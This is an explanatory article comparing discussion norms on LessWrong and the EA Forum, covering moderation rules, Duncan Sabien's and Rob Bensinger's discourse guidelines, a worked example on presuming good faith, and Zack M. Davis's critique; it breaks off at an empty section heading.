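# Civility, charity and steelmanning norms on LessWrong and the EA Forum

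## The two forums, their rules and the terms in dispute

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum are public discussion websites where researchers, students, donors and interested amateurs argue about artificial intelligence, philanthropy and how to reason well. Both have unusually detailed norms for argument, under which users should be civil, presume that others mean what they write, and represent opposing views fairly. The two communities share a vocabulary for these norms ("charity", "steelmanning", "good faith"), but their members have disagreed for years about which ones help people find the truth and which ones moderators should enforce with penalties.

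### The two sites

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, started LessWrong in 2009. According to Ruby's *LessWrong FAQ* (2019), which the site's staff have since revised, a large community formed around the Sequences, his long series of blog posts on bias, evidence and belief. Activity declined in the mid-2010s, after Yudkowsky turned to writing fiction and Scott Alexander, another leading contributor, moved to his own blog. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, according to a short history on the EA Forum. In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure, which is now the site's parent organisation, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page. Donations fund Lightcone. The team also built the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical researchers. Posts there automatically appear on LessWrong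 too.

The EA Forum is a forum for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, runs the forum. It has the same voting system as LessWrong, and many people write on both sites.

Ruby, LessWrong's lead moderator, wrote the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023) for the newcomers then arriving in large numbers. According to a footnote in the guide, one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" for founding the site was the hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI. Many early members came to believe that AI would matter enormously for humanity's future, and effective altruists took up the same cause. Ruby writes that the present LessWrong team works on the site mainly because its members want powerful AI to turn out well. One commenter objected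 to the guide's description of a site about rationality, since a newcomer browsing the latest posts would find that most of them were about AI. A good deal of the public argument about AI risk therefore takes place in comment threads, under rules written by the staff of two small organisations.

### What the terms mean

An invented exchange helps to distinguish the terms. Suppose a user named Mara writes, under a post about a new AI model, that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives and that their safety teams are there for decoration. Tom, who works on one of those teams, thinks she is wrong and is about to reply.

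*Civility* means avoiding insults, mockery and needless rudeness, whatever one thinks of the argument. Tom may tell Mara flatly that her second claim is false, but he may not call her hysterical or joke about doomsday cults. Civility doesn't require him to understand her, so he can be polite while responding to a claim she never made.

*Charity* means preferring a reasonable reading of what someone said to an unreasonable one. "Gambling with everyone's lives" could mean that the companies want people to die, or that disaster is certain, but few people who write this mean either. Mara more likely means that the companies accept some real chance of catastrophe on behalf of people who never agreed to it. By "decoration" she probably means that the safety teams have no power to stop a release, not that they do no work. A charitable reply responds to those readings. Users also say "charity" loosely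 to mean kindness in general, and sometimes steelmanning, so two people arguing about charity can easily be talking about different things.

*Strawmanning* is answering a weaker or more extreme claim than the one the other person made. Tom would be doing it if he replied that his team can hardly be decorative because it published a dozen papers last year. That may be true, but Mara complained about power, and he would be answering a complaint about effort. People can strawman without malice, just by reading too fast.

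In *steelmanning*, by contrast, Tom answers the strongest version of Mara's position, even if she did not put it that way. He might write that safety staff can be able and sincere and still change very little, because a company in a race would fall behind its rivals if it acted on a bad test result. He then replies to that argument. It is a better argument than the one Mara gave, and other readers may benefit from seeing it answered. But it may not be what she believes. If she really thinks the safety teams are insincere, Tom's reply about competition between companies gives her no reason to change her mind.

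The *Ideological Turing Test*, or ITT, tests whether you can state an opponent's view as clearly and persuasively as its holders do. Tom would pass if Mara and others who share her position accepted his description of it as their own. He has to include the premises they rely on, even those he thinks are weak. A steelman would replace those premises with better ones, so someone can build an impressive steelman and still fail the test.

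*Good faith* means arguing for one's real reasons, and *bad faith* means pretending to have other reasons. If Tom presumes good faith, he assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Mara believes the companies are reckless, and does not hint that she wrote the comment to raise money for a campaign group. A person arguing in either good or bad faith can be rude or courteous. Many users apply "bad faith" more widely, to any evasive or hostile arguing, so it is often hard to tell what someone accused of bad faith is supposed to have done.

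### The EA Forum's guide

The Forum's rules are on a single page, Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum*. Lizka Vaintrob has since left the Forum's staff, and other people have written parts of the current text. The guide opens with a short statement of essentials under the headings of kindness, relevance and honesty. The kindness rules are to stay civil "at the minimum", not to sneer or be snarky, and "in general" to assume good faith. Moderators may delete unnecessary rudeness, and may issue warnings or bans for it.

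In that passage, the threat of deletion and bans applies to rudeness. The advice to assume good faith is hedged and has no penalty of its own. If Tom politely suggests that Mara has an ulterior motive, he has gone against the guide's advice, but whether a moderator would act depends on whether the suggestion also counts as needless rudeness.

The body of the guide has the same mixture. One heading reads "Strong discussion norms", with a note in brackets that the moderators enforce them, and two lists follow. The first is a list of things that the moderators encourage:

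- a generous and collaborative approach to other users
- a "scout mindset", meaning the drive to see what is there and not to make one's own side win
- writing to inform people instead of persuading them
- clarity about what you believe, why you believe it and what would change your mind

These seem hard to enforce, since a moderator can hardly delete a comment for lacking curiosity. The second list is more practical to enforce. It covers things that the moderators discourage "and may delete or edit out": unnecessary rudeness or offensiveness, deliberate flamebait and trolling, hate speech, harassment and threats, revealing the name of an anonymous user, deliberate misgendering, deliberate misinformation or manipulation, dangerous information, spam, and clickbait titles, including titles in capital letters. It also covers any other behaviour that interferes with good discussion, such as mass-downvoting.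 The newest version of Lizka's page adds a rule that an author must disclose machine-written text at the top of a post if it makes up more than a tenth of the whole.

Under the guide's footnote on harassment, disagreeing with people, criticising them, downvoting them or even annoying them does not count as harassment. Menacing them, directing abuse at them or following them around the site does, as does anything else that would discourage a reasonable person from taking part. The moderators intend to apply the norms more firmly on more sensitive topics, and they want new comments to become more thoughtful as a discussion heats up. They are therefore most likely to step in on an angry thread about an AI company's conduct.

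The advice on representing opponents fairly comes well after the heading "Softer discussion norms and tips", in a passage on disagreement and criticism. Users should approach a disagreement with curiosity and try to work out why the other person thinks as they do. They should consider criticising supportively, and they may leave a discussion whenever they like and need not answer every comment. They should respond to "the strongest plausible interpretation of what someone says" instead of a weaker one that is easier to attack. That last sentence also appears in the guidelines of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, which Lizka credits in a footnote for some of the guide's wording.

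The sentence is a demand for charity, though it sounds like steelmanning and people often take it for that. The word "steelman" does not appear in the guide. An interpretation is a reading of what the other person said, and "plausible" limits that reading to what they could have meant. Under this advice, Tom should take "decoration" to mean "without power", but he need not construct the argument about racing companies for Mara, because nothing in her comment suggests it.

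The Forum's moderators describe themselves as "pretty light on moderation". They tell authors when they have removed something and are willing to discuss whether a revised version would be acceptable. Anyone can appeal through a form, anonymously if they prefer. When the Forum moved to its current software in 2018, a staff member wrote in a comment under *What’s changing with the new Forum* that the team was aiming for "slightly less active" moderation than LessWrong's. The remark was about how staff sort posts into categories, but it fits the general difference between the sites fairly well.

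### LessWrong's guidelines and what stands behind them

LessWrong has no equivalent of the EA Forum's guide, and its expectations are scattered over several texts. In the *LessWrong FAQ*, the staff apologize for not having a recent document that represents the whole site. They describe moderation as "case-law", in which moderators decide each situation as it comes up, based on an overall assessment, and write up their reasons.

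The commenting guidelines in the FAQ are short, and Ruby introduces them as preferences. Users should aim to explain rather than persuade, and to give their own perspective rather than report a group's consensus or lean on authorities. When they disagree, they should get curious and try to find out what the other person is thinking and the model of the world behind it, and not "just assume they're dumb or evil". This last guideline combines a presumption of good faith with something close to the Ideological Turing Test, since Tom would follow it by trying to learn what Mara really thinks rather than looking for the best thing she could have said.

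Much of the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* describes how people on the site behave, without phrasing it as orders. Ruby tells newcomers that people there try to work out what is true rather than argue to win, put probabilities on their beliefs, say what would change their minds, and applaud a person for saying "oops". For readers who want more detail, Ruby links to two users' lists of discourse guidelines, Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) and Rob Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), but warns that they are "not official LessWrong site guidelines". Both lists are still unofficial. A user who recommended Sabien's list to a newcomer in *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* called it a decent pointer to local expectations, though "not universally agreed upon".

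The explicit rules at the end of Ruby's guide forbid users from creating extra accounts to vote for themselves, opening new accounts to escape a moderator's decision, and soliciting votes. The FAQ has two similar "hard" rules, against abusive voting and evading a ban. Neither text explicitly prohibits rudeness, but the FAQ's list of moderators' day-to-day tasks includes keeping an eye on discussions so that they "remain productive and civil". Moderators also warn users whose behaviour harms the quality of discussion, usually in private first and later in public, and lock threads that become too heated.

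That deliberately leaves a great deal to the moderators' judgement. When several users wanted the site to adopt something like the new lists, Ruby answered in *Should LW have an official list of norms?* (2023) that a list might work well for introducing newcomers but that declaring official norms would be "fraught". Ruby expected people to optimise for compliance and lose sight of the truth. They would argue like lawyers, and bystanders would have to decide whether something "was really a strawman". Ruby added that users who say new and interesting things sometimes also break the rules and say dumb things. A few weeks later, *Thoughts on LessWrong norms, the Art of Discourse, and moderator mandate* (Ruby, 2023) described the existing practice, in which moderators apply their own understanding of good discussion. Any written principles are an attempt to convey that understanding, and a moderator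 may act against conduct that none of them covers. Ruby acknowledged that moderators could make bad calls or be biased, and so favoured making decisions in the open.

The most prominent recent case followed this pattern. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Oliver Habryka (2025), the site's head administrator, banned a long-standing and prolific commenter for three years. There was no numbered rule for Achmiz to have broken. Habryka wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to get Achmiz to become a good commenter "by my lights", and he drew some "case law" from the decision for future use.

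In spring 2023, as interest in AI brought a wave of new accounts, LessWrong's staff announced heavier moderation, "especially for newer users" (*LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, 2023). Moderators now read every new user's first post and first comment before it appears. They look for a clear introduction, a grasp of the site's basic ideas about reasoning, and some awareness of earlier LessWrong writing on the subject. Ruby warns that the bar is particularly high for newcomers who write about AI. Rejected submissions go to a public page without the author's name, so that others can check the decisions. The EA Forum's staff also hold back a new user's first post from the front page, but they check it only for spam and breaches of the norms. A courteous, honest but rather muddled first post about AI risk would probably be accepted on the EA Forum and might well be rejected on LessWrong.

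The rules on LessWrong vary from post to post because authors can moderate the comments on their own posts. Habryka (2018), in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, gave established users this power once they had chosen one of three styles. "Easy Going" authors delete only obvious spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" authors apply particular rules they set out in advance, and "Reign of Terror" authors delete whatever they judge annoying or counterproductive. Authors can also ban a user from one post or from all their posts. To moderate comments, an author now needs 50 karma (the running total of votes on a user's writing) for posts on a personal blog and 2,000 for posts on the front page. If Mara's comment is on a post by a "Reign of Terror" author, that author can delete it for being annoying, whatever the site's moderators think of it.

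### Enforced, encouraged and admired

The norms fall into three groups. A norm is *enforced* if moderators have said they will act on a breach, *encouraged* if an official text recommends it without attaching a penalty, and *admired* if people on the site praise it but nobody in charge has asked for it.

| Demand | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sneering or needless rudeness | Enforced | Enforced at moderators' discretion, without a written rule |
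| No harassment, threats or hate speech | Enforced | Not in the FAQ or the New User's Guide; left to discretion |
| No deliberate misinformation or manipulation | Enforced | Not in the FAQ or the New User's Guide; left to discretion |
| No vote-rigging or ban evasion | Enforced | Enforced |
| Assume good faith | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Explain or inform; don't persuade | Encouraged | Encouraged in comments; a condition for placing a post on the front page |
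| State your confidence and what would change your mind | Encouraged | Admired, though moderators look for similar habits in a newcomer's first post |
| Answer the strongest plausible interpretation | Encouraged | Absent from both texts |
| Admit mistakes openly | Encouraged | Admired |
| Steelman the other side, or pass an ITT | Admired | Admired |

Neither forum requires steelmanning. The EA Forum's guide, the LessWrong FAQ and the New User's Guide don't even suggest it, and none of them mentions the Ideological Turing Test by name. Steelmanning's reputation as a rule comes from users' essays and habits, and the idea has been around on the forums longer than the current rules. The closest official guidance is the EA Forum's tip about plausible interpretations, which users can ignore without breaking any rule.

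The rules cover strawmanning less clearly. If Tom honestly misreads Mara and replies politely, he breaks no enforced rule on either site. If he misrepresents her on purpose, the EA Forum's ban on deliberate manipulation would seem to apply, but a moderator would first have to judge his intent, which is far harder than spotting rudeness. So Tom is, in theory, safer replying politely to a claim Mara never made than replying contemptuously to the one she meant.

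Moderators on both sites can message a user privately, issue a public warning, delete a comment, or ban the user temporarily or permanently. LessWrong's moderators can also lock a thread, take away a user's right to vote, and limit how often a user may post or comment (a *rate limit*).

Votes can enforce norms that are otherwise only encouraged. The staff of both sites ask people to vote on whether a contribution is worth having, and LessWrong has a separate agreement button on comments, so that readers can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Voters can downvote a strawman, a sneer or a lack of curiosity as they see fit. LessWrong's software automatically imposes rate limits on heavily downvoted users, so a user who repeatedly attacks strawmen can be rate-limited without a moderator ever ruling on whether his comments misrepresented anyone. Ruby wrote in 2023 that when the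 LessWrong moderators did act, it was almost always against people whom other users had already voted down, or surely would have.

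## The case for presuming good faith

Duncan Sabien made perhaps the fullest case for presuming good faith in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a list of guidelines he posted on LessWrong in January 2023. Sabien used to work at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. He argues that most apparent bad faith is misunderstanding, that people who answer it in kind tend to make things worse, and that a little patience has fewer downsides than they fear.

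### How Sabien drew up the list

Sabien worked on drafts for over a year. He first tried to derive good norms from scratch while imagining how various LessWrong readers would object, but the drafts sprawled and he gave up on that approach. He then listed thirteen people he considered unusually good at this kind of discussion, including Yudkowsky, Habryka, Bensinger, the writer Julia Galef and the journalist Kelsey Piper, and wrote down what they did that made them stand out. He estimated that they do these things 10 to 1,000 times as often as the general population, and 2 to 10 times as often as the median LessWrong user.

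This is a sensible way to find candidate norms but weak evidence that they work. Sabien chose the writers and judged what set them apart himself, without comparing samples of their writing with anyone else's. The writers may also be worth reading for other reasons, such as knowing their subjects well.

Sabien's "guidelines" are looser than rules. They mark places where extra effort is usually worthwhile. Someone can follow every guideline and still argue badly, and breaking one is sometimes right. But the burden of proof is on the person who breaks it, who should have a specific reason and be willing to discuss it. Guidelines also make some requests acceptable. If Mara politely asks Tom how confident he is that his team could stop a release, Tom should by default take the question as friendly.

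In brief, and numbered from zero as in the original, the guidelines are:

- **0.** Expect good discussion to take energy.
- **1.** Don't say things that are plainly false.
- **2.** Keep what you observed apart from what you inferred, and let others see the difference.
- **3.** Work out roughly how confident you are, and make it clear.
- **4.** Make your claims clear and testable, or admit that you haven't.
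- **5.** Aim to converge on the truth, and behave as if the other person is doing the same.
- **6.** Keep at least two hypotheses that fit what you know.
- **7.** Keep what someone said apart from what it implies or sounds like to you.
- **8.** Let people restate, clarify or withdraw their points.
- **9.** Don't exploit ambiguous words, for instance by making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack.
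- **10.** Hold yourself to the highest standard when you judge what is going on in someone else's mind.

Sabien accepts that the effort this takes will put some people off commenting. He often answers "correct, thank you" when they complain that they would never say anything if it took that much work.

### The guidelines on charity

Five of the guidelines (5 to 8, and 10) concern charity in some sense. Sabien advises users to behave as if others are aiming at the truth, but he doesn't ask them to believe it of everybody. He writes that even on LessWrong, lots of people put other goals first for a substantial part of the time. He wants users to start from the presumption and drop it if contrary evidence builds up. Suppose Mara ignores Tom's best point and repeats that the safety teams are decoration. Sabien would have Tom name the point she passed over, admit that her silence is making him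 suspicious, and ask for her reasons, rather than tell her that she is obviously not interested in an answer.

In *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting*, the LessWrong writer Zack M. Davis objected to the word "convergence" in Sabien's guideline, arguing that people should aim for the truth without also aiming for agreement. Sabien later conceded, under the user gjm's post *On aiming for convergence on truth*, that he had worded the guideline poorly.

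The advice to keep two hypotheses rests on a distinction between bets and beliefs. Sabien imagines a bag with 70 red marbles and 30 green ones. If you have to predict the next ten draws, your best single guess is ten reds, but it would be silly to *believe* that all ten will be red, because the chance of that is less than 3%. Tom makes a similar bet when he answers Mara, because he has to treat her as either sincere or insincere. He can still keep in mind how likely the other possibility is, and he should be able to say what else would explain her behaviour if his favourite theory is wrong.

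One commenter thought that expecting people in a conversation to keep two hypotheses open could do damage, because it treats them as equally well informed. Often one person has studied the question for years and rejected the alternatives long ago. This objection seems right for many factual disputes, but it is weaker when the hypothesis is about a stranger's motives, since few people have spent years studying those.

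Sabien sums up his seventh guideline as "don't strawman", but he thinks the usual definition of strawmanning, misrepresenting a position *in order to* knock it down, is misleading. He finds it hard to believe that even a fifth of the cases he has come across involved deliberate deception. More often, a speaker says A, a listener finds it obvious that A implies B, and the listener attacks B without noticing the step in between. The speaker, who never said B, feels misrepresented, and the listener, who thinks the reply was relevant, can't see why. Sabien's remedy is to state the missing step. If Tom thinks that calling a safety team "decoration" amounts to calling its members frauds, he should say so, so that Mara can dispute the inference.

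Sabien thinks an author who says "that's not what I meant" should generally get to start over. If critics keep attacking the first clumsy version, authors become afraid to think aloud, and they have little reason to correct themselves, since the correction won't spare them. As some protection against abuse, critics can still say that the first version sounded abhorrent and ask the author to show some understanding of what was wrong with it. Sabien accepts that a few people will get away with more as a result, but he thinks that is less harmful than making everyone else afraid to revise.

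Sabien writes that people are sometimes lying, irrational or mistaken about their own motives, and that a blanket ban on discussing this would be crippling. But someone who has to defend their sanity or honesty has little attention left for the argument. He therefore recommends that anyone who suggests such a thing admit openly that it is rude, quote the remarks that led to it, and name a fair test that would show it to be wrong. He describes this guideline as the one least about sound reasoning and most about social dynamics. A commenter who liked most of the guidelines found this one new and not yet well argued.

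### Why two extra chances

Sabien's argument depends on the factual claim that misunderstandings and small, forgivable lapses outnumber real bad faith "by a large amount". He therefore warns against playing tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying whatever the other side did last.

Suppose Tom sincerely asks Mara what she would have the companies do instead. Mara reads the question as a sneer and sneers back. Tom doesn't know he gave offence, so he thinks Mara started it and responds in kind. His sneer seems to confirm Mara's first reading. If they keep copying each other, that one misreading is enough to keep them hostile until somebody breaks the pattern, and each can honestly say the other began it. If Mara had let the first remark pass, Tom's next comment would have been an ordinary one and the quarrel would not have started.

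Sabien therefore recommends giving people "two extra chances" to show that they are trying to cooperate, by letting a provocation pass once or twice more than you otherwise would. He expects this to do little harm, because people acting in bad faith will usually reveal it soon. He adds that many people who would like to cooperate have learned from bad experiences to retaliate at the slightest provocation, and that a patient reply may persuade some of them to cooperate.

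He bases his view of how common bad faith is on his own experience of arguments, not on a count, and other experienced users disagree with him. One commenter, who accepted nearly all of the other guidelines, thought that people who aren't trying to reach the truth are common and important enough that nobody should be blamed for not presuming good faith.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that disagreement. Suppose 5 of every 100 people you argue with are in bad faith and the rest are honest. Suppose also that some sign of bad faith, such as ignoring your main point, appears in 20% of exchanges with honest people and 80% of exchanges with people in bad faith.

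If you condemn everyone who shows the sign in a single exchange, you will condemn 95 × 0.2 = 19 honest people and 5 × 0.8 = 4 dishonest ones. Most of the people you condemn will be honest, even though the sign is four times as common among the dishonest. If you instead give everyone two more chances and condemn only those who show the sign in all three exchanges, you will condemn 95 × 0.2³, or about 0.8, honest people and 5 × 0.8³, or about 2.6, dishonest ones.

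| Signs you require | Honest people you condemn | Dishonest people you condemn | Dishonest share of those you condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 exchange | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| 2 in 2 exchanges | 3.8 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 3 in 3 exchanges | 0.8 | 2.6 | 77% |

The patient judge misses about half of the dishonest people, while the impatient judge misses one in five. Patience also takes 30 extra exchanges, a second with each of the 23 people who showed the sign once and a third with each of the 7 who showed it twice. About 7 of those exchanges are with dishonest people. In return, the patient judge spares about 18 honest people. Leaving the time aside, patience is better unless letting a dishonest person through is more than about 13 times as bad as condemning an honest one. It seems unlikely to be that bad when the worst outcome is a tedious comment thread, but it could be if the person may be committing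 fraud or harassing somebody.

The trade-off also depends on how common bad faith is. Each sign multiplies the odds of bad faith by four, so if more than a fifth of the people you meet are in bad faith, one sign makes it more likely than not that a person is. If half of them are, judging on one sign catches 40 dishonest people and misjudges 10 honest ones. Sabien and the commenter who objected could therefore both be giving sound advice, but for different forums or for different topics on the same forum.

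The least realistic part of the calculation is multiplying 0.2 by itself, which treats the three signs as independent. An honest person who sets off your alarm once may be more likely to do it again, because the cause may be lasting, such as a blunt style or an upbringing with different manners. In the extreme case, a fifth of honest people set off the alarm every time and the rest never do. The same 19 people then set it off all three times, so the extra chances spare none of them. Retaliation also makes the signs dependent, since a person you have just insulted is more likely to behave badly in the next exchange.

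The person judging someone else's good faith can also be the source of the problem. *Truth or Dare* (Sabien, 2025), a long essay about trust posted on LessWrong that May, gives an example. A man Sabien calls Mitchell had said something harsh about a friend of Sabien's. When Sabien expressed surprise, clumsily by his own admission, Mitchell swore at him. Mitchell was sure Sabien was hostile because of an earlier exchange, which he had read as hostile because of one before that, going back to 2020. Mitchell would have counted at least three signs of hostility, but if Sabien's account is right, they amounted to little more than one ambiguous episode, since each later reading relied on the one before. The account is one-sided, and Sabien reconstructed part of it without access to the original thread, but the mechanism is plausible.

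Keeping a running tally of signs can condemn honest people even when the signs are independent. If you condemn anyone who reaches three signs, however long it takes, then on the invented numbers you will have condemned about 31 of the 95 honest people after ten exchanges with each. Two extra chances protect honest people over a few exchanges, but over years the frequency of the sign matters. Sabien's other advice, to test the suspicion, also helps. He writes that Mitchell failed to run any check that could tell a hostile Sabien from a clumsy one. A direct question can supply a new kind of evidence, whereas waiting for the same sign to recur may only repeat the original mistake.

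### How "Truth or Dare" extends the argument

The worked example treats the share of people acting in bad faith as fixed, but Sabien argues in *Truth or Dare* that each person partly creates it. People who expect hostility become guarded and quick to accuse, which provokes hostility in others. Relaxed and friendly people also stop inviting them, so the company they have left really is worse, and they have good evidence for their suspicions. Sabien compares this to the spread of prions, misfolded proteins that make neighbouring proteins misfold as well.

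He calls the result a memetic trap, a set of beliefs that can explain away any evidence against them. Someone convinced that people are manipulative can dismiss kindness as what a clever manipulator would show. Two people on the same street can then report very different rates of bad faith and both be right about their own lives. If so, presuming good faith may lower the rate of bad faith you meet later, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out.

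Sabien's evidence is mostly stories, and some of them are reasons not to be too optimistic about presuming good faith. He tried to start afresh with Mitchell two or three times, about as many chances as he recommends giving, but he still ended up losing his temper and blocking Mitchell. He describes habitually making bets with a 90% chance of a very good outcome and a 10% chance of a bad but bearable one. He says one of these bets, appointing a moderator for his own chat server, was a disaster.

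He also recognises that trust is easier for people who can withstand a loss, and illustrates this with a stag hunt, a thought experiment about cooperation. Each player can spend 2 units to catch a rabbit worth 3, or spend 5 on a joint hunt that returns 10, but only if everybody takes part. A player with 15 units can survive one failed hunt, but a player with only 5 is ruined if a single person drops out, and can reasonably settle for rabbits. Similarly, giving people extra chances on a forum takes a little of an established user's time, but may be much harder on someone who has already been through a campaign of harassment.

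Near the end, Sabien tells readers not to trust Davis about what makes for productive discussion, because Davis "does not understand how high-trust, high-cooperation dynamics work" and has never seen them. Two years earlier, Sabien had demanded the highest standard for this kind of claim about what is in another person's head. He presented this one as his own impression, formed over years of interactions, but he originally gave no quotations or links and did not say what would change his mind. After complaints from readers and a request from Davis, he agreed that he should have included links. Davis replied in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*. He granted that expectations can sometimes fulfil themselves, but doubted that they explain as much as real differences in trustworthiness. He also denied that trust leads to right answers.

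### A sign in a shared garden

Other critics of the 2023 list objected more to its presentation than to its content. One commenter said it felt as though somebody had walked into a garden where the commenter spends time and put up a sign listing the rules. Regular visitors would know the sign had no authority, but newcomers would assume they had to obey it. The commenter would have much preferred a sign saying that Sabien personally thought these norms would be neat, and why.

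Sabien replied that he had considered calling the post "Duncan's Basics" but decided against it because he thought the guidelines were much closer to an objectively correct description of good discussion than to one user's opinion, and a more modest title would have understated his claim. LessWrong had almost nothing to show a beginner who asked how to take part, and he expected any attempt to write a list collectively to fail because of endless vetoes. He thought it would be an improvement if newcomers took his list as a general guide. The commenter answered that the guidelines were neither easy to evaluate nor self-evidently useful, and that a newcomer had no reason to assume Sabien was more likely to be right.

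The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Sabien's reply assumes that the guidelines are correct, which was the point in question, and his way of deriving them can't show whether they are. He had also blocked some users, including Davis, from commenting on his posts. Another commenter, who mostly agreed with him about norms, complained that people who rejected the list could not say so in the comments. Readers might easily have mistaken their silence for agreement.

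### Bensinger's version

Rob Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, from February 2023, comes closer to the sign that the commenter wanted. Bensinger liked Sabien's list, but it didn't match his own idea of the basics, so he wrote another, partly to see where people would differ. He named his ten elements after qualities, such as "Truth-Seeking" and "Reality-Minding", because he wanted readers to consider them as ideas rather than obey them as commands.

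The two lists overlap a good deal. Under "Alternative-Minding", Bensinger asks people to distinguish between what someone literally said, what they probably meant, and any conclusion about the person. He also asks them to paraphrase opposing views and check whether people who hold those views think the paraphrase passes an Ideological Turing Test. Sabien mentions that test only as something a misunderstood person might request.

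They differ more over civility. None of Sabien's guidelines requires politeness as such, so a curt and scornful comment could satisfy nearly all of them. Bensinger addresses civility directly in his ninth element, Goodwill. He asks people to reward good reasoning in others, such as a change of mind, more than comes naturally, and to lean towards "carrots over sticks, forgiveness over punishment, and civility over incivility", except in a space set aside for rougher argument. Sabien's worry about punishing people for their first drafts gives a reason for the rewards, because people who get only jeers for admitting a mistake will stop admitting mistakes.

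In a footnote, Bensinger explains that Goodwill does not require assuming that everyone is honest or has good intentions. He relates it to a rule of thumb that people should argue as if they were *role-playing* being on the same side as those who disagree with them, which he describes as a very strong default that can be overridden. This makes explicit what Sabien's phrase "behave as if" only implies. Tom can privately think there is a 60% chance that Mara is sincere and still reply as he would to a colleague, without letting his doubt show in his tone.

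A user who declined to vote for the post in LessWrong's annual review said this approach seems out of place in some cases, such as the dispute over the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels. The reviewer thought that unions defend the law with terrible and disingenuous arguments, and that it would be fine to repeal it without persuading them or answering every point. A commenter on the EA Forum made a similar complaint about public debates, where creationists have often won over the audience against scientists with better evidence.

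Bensinger replied that he had written his norms for a community trying to work out together what is true. They leave room for noticing bad actors and responding to them, but he wrote that if he were advising people specifically on how to deal with bad actors, no version of Goodwill would be in his top ten recommendations.

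## The case for judging arguments and ignoring manners

Zack M. Davis, who objected to Sabien's word "convergence", also disagrees with both lists on a broader point. He argues that readers should judge an argument on its merits, and that it hardly matters whether the person making it is friendly, cooperative or even sincere. He thinks norms that draw attention to these qualities can give people a respectable excuse for ignoring good criticism. He made this case in four LessWrong posts in 2023 and returned to it in January 2026. He says he is relatively comfortable in places where people may be harsh if they are prepared for harshness in return, but he attributes this to his temperament and accepts that other rules may suit other people.

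### Arguing as betting

In the first post, Davis compared debate with a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if some event happens. Suppose the market price implies an 85% chance of rain on Saturday. A share that pays $1 if Saturday is dry then costs 15 cents. A trader called Kimber, who puts the chance of rain at 80%, thinks the share is worth 20 cents, so she expects to make 5 cents on each one. If she has enough money, she keeps buying until the market price also implies 80%. She is trying to profit from what she sees as the other traders' mistake, not to agree with them. If her forecast is better than theirs, her trades make the price more accurate.

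Davis thinks a good forum works in much the same way. If the regulars on a history forum agree that coal was a major cause of the Industrial Revolution, a visitor who knows nothing about the subject has no reason to comment, but one with data on when towns near coalfields began to grow can win esteem by pointing out something the others had missed. They may all end up agreeing, but only as a by-product of correcting one another. So Davis finds it odd to tell people in a dispute to act as if the other side is also trying to converge on the truth. If Tom thought Mara's reasoning was that reliable, he would adopt her opinion instead of arguing with it.

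Davis thinks people get better at reasoning by arguing out their real disagreements, and that imitating the agreement of perfect reasoners only produces fake agreement. To anyone who says that perfect reasoners would never disagree and that people should try to be more like them, he replies that perfect reasoners would never bet against each other either, yet LessWrong users encourage betting because putting money on a number makes people think more carefully.

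One commenter found a weakness in the comparison. A trader with an excellent weather model would profit from keeping it secret while everyone else trusted a bad one. A forum user with the same incentives would explain as little as possible and phrase things offensively, so that opponents would get angry and stay wrong. The commenter concluded that a forum has to reward clear explanation as well as being right, and could also choose to reward people for not enraging each other. Davis agreed that this was an important difference and that his post had not addressed it.

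### What a debater might want

The user gjm published a long reply in April 2023. It distinguishes seven goals that someone in Tom's position might have:

- *win*: look clever and good, and make Mara look foolish or wicked
- *learn*: end up with the right view himself
- *teach*: have Mara end up with the right view, whichever of them held it first
- *convince*: have Mara end up with his view
- *expound*: have the audience end up with his view
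- *avoid conflict*: back away from any sharp disagreement
- *agree*: end up with the same view as Mara, right or wrong

gjm took Sabien to be recommending a combination of learning and teaching. Two people who pursue both will usually move closer together, but they can expect that result without aiming at it. Sabien said that this account of his position would earn at least a B+ on an Ideological Turing Test. If it is right, much of the market comparison misses its target. Kimber starts out disagreeing with the market, but her trades bring the price closer to her estimate, which is convergence. Davis conceded that he had been sloppy in using "diverge" to mean starting out apart.

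They also argued about whether disagreement is a form of disrespect, an idea Davis took from the economist Robin Hanson. Davis reasoned that if you still disagree with people after hearing them, you must think something is wrong with how they form beliefs. gjm imagined proving a theorem and then hearing that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had proved the opposite. Even after finding no error in the proof, gjm might see a 70% chance that the mistake was gjm's own, a 25% chance that it was Tao's, and a 5% chance of something else, such as a misunderstanding about what Tao had proved. After further checking, gjm might be 95% sure that Tao was wrong, but would still consider him honest and skilful, and would do well to treat him that way. Davis answered that gjm's estimate of Tao's competence should fall a little, and that this is all he means by disrespect. That seems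 correct, but such a small fall is no reason to stop presuming that Tao is after the truth.

Another commenter asked what anyone would do differently if they aimed for "convergence on truth" rather than just truth. Two people can both get closer to the truth while moving further apart. If the true value is 100, and one person's estimate moves from 1 to 2 while the other's moves from 3 to 10, both have improved but the gap has grown from 2 to 8. gjm agreed that this can happen but thought it unusual, especially when the two are talking to each other.

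To show the practical difference, gjm described an argument with a sceptic about how much the climate will warm by 2100. You could look up the latest figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which might improve your own estimate but probably wouldn't change the sceptic's. Or you could compare your best reasons, and both of you might learn something. The commenter supported comparing reasons but thought the word "convergence" added nothing. They now had little left to dispute about the word, but they still disagreed about whether people who argue need to cooperate at all.

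### Whether debaters can cheat each other

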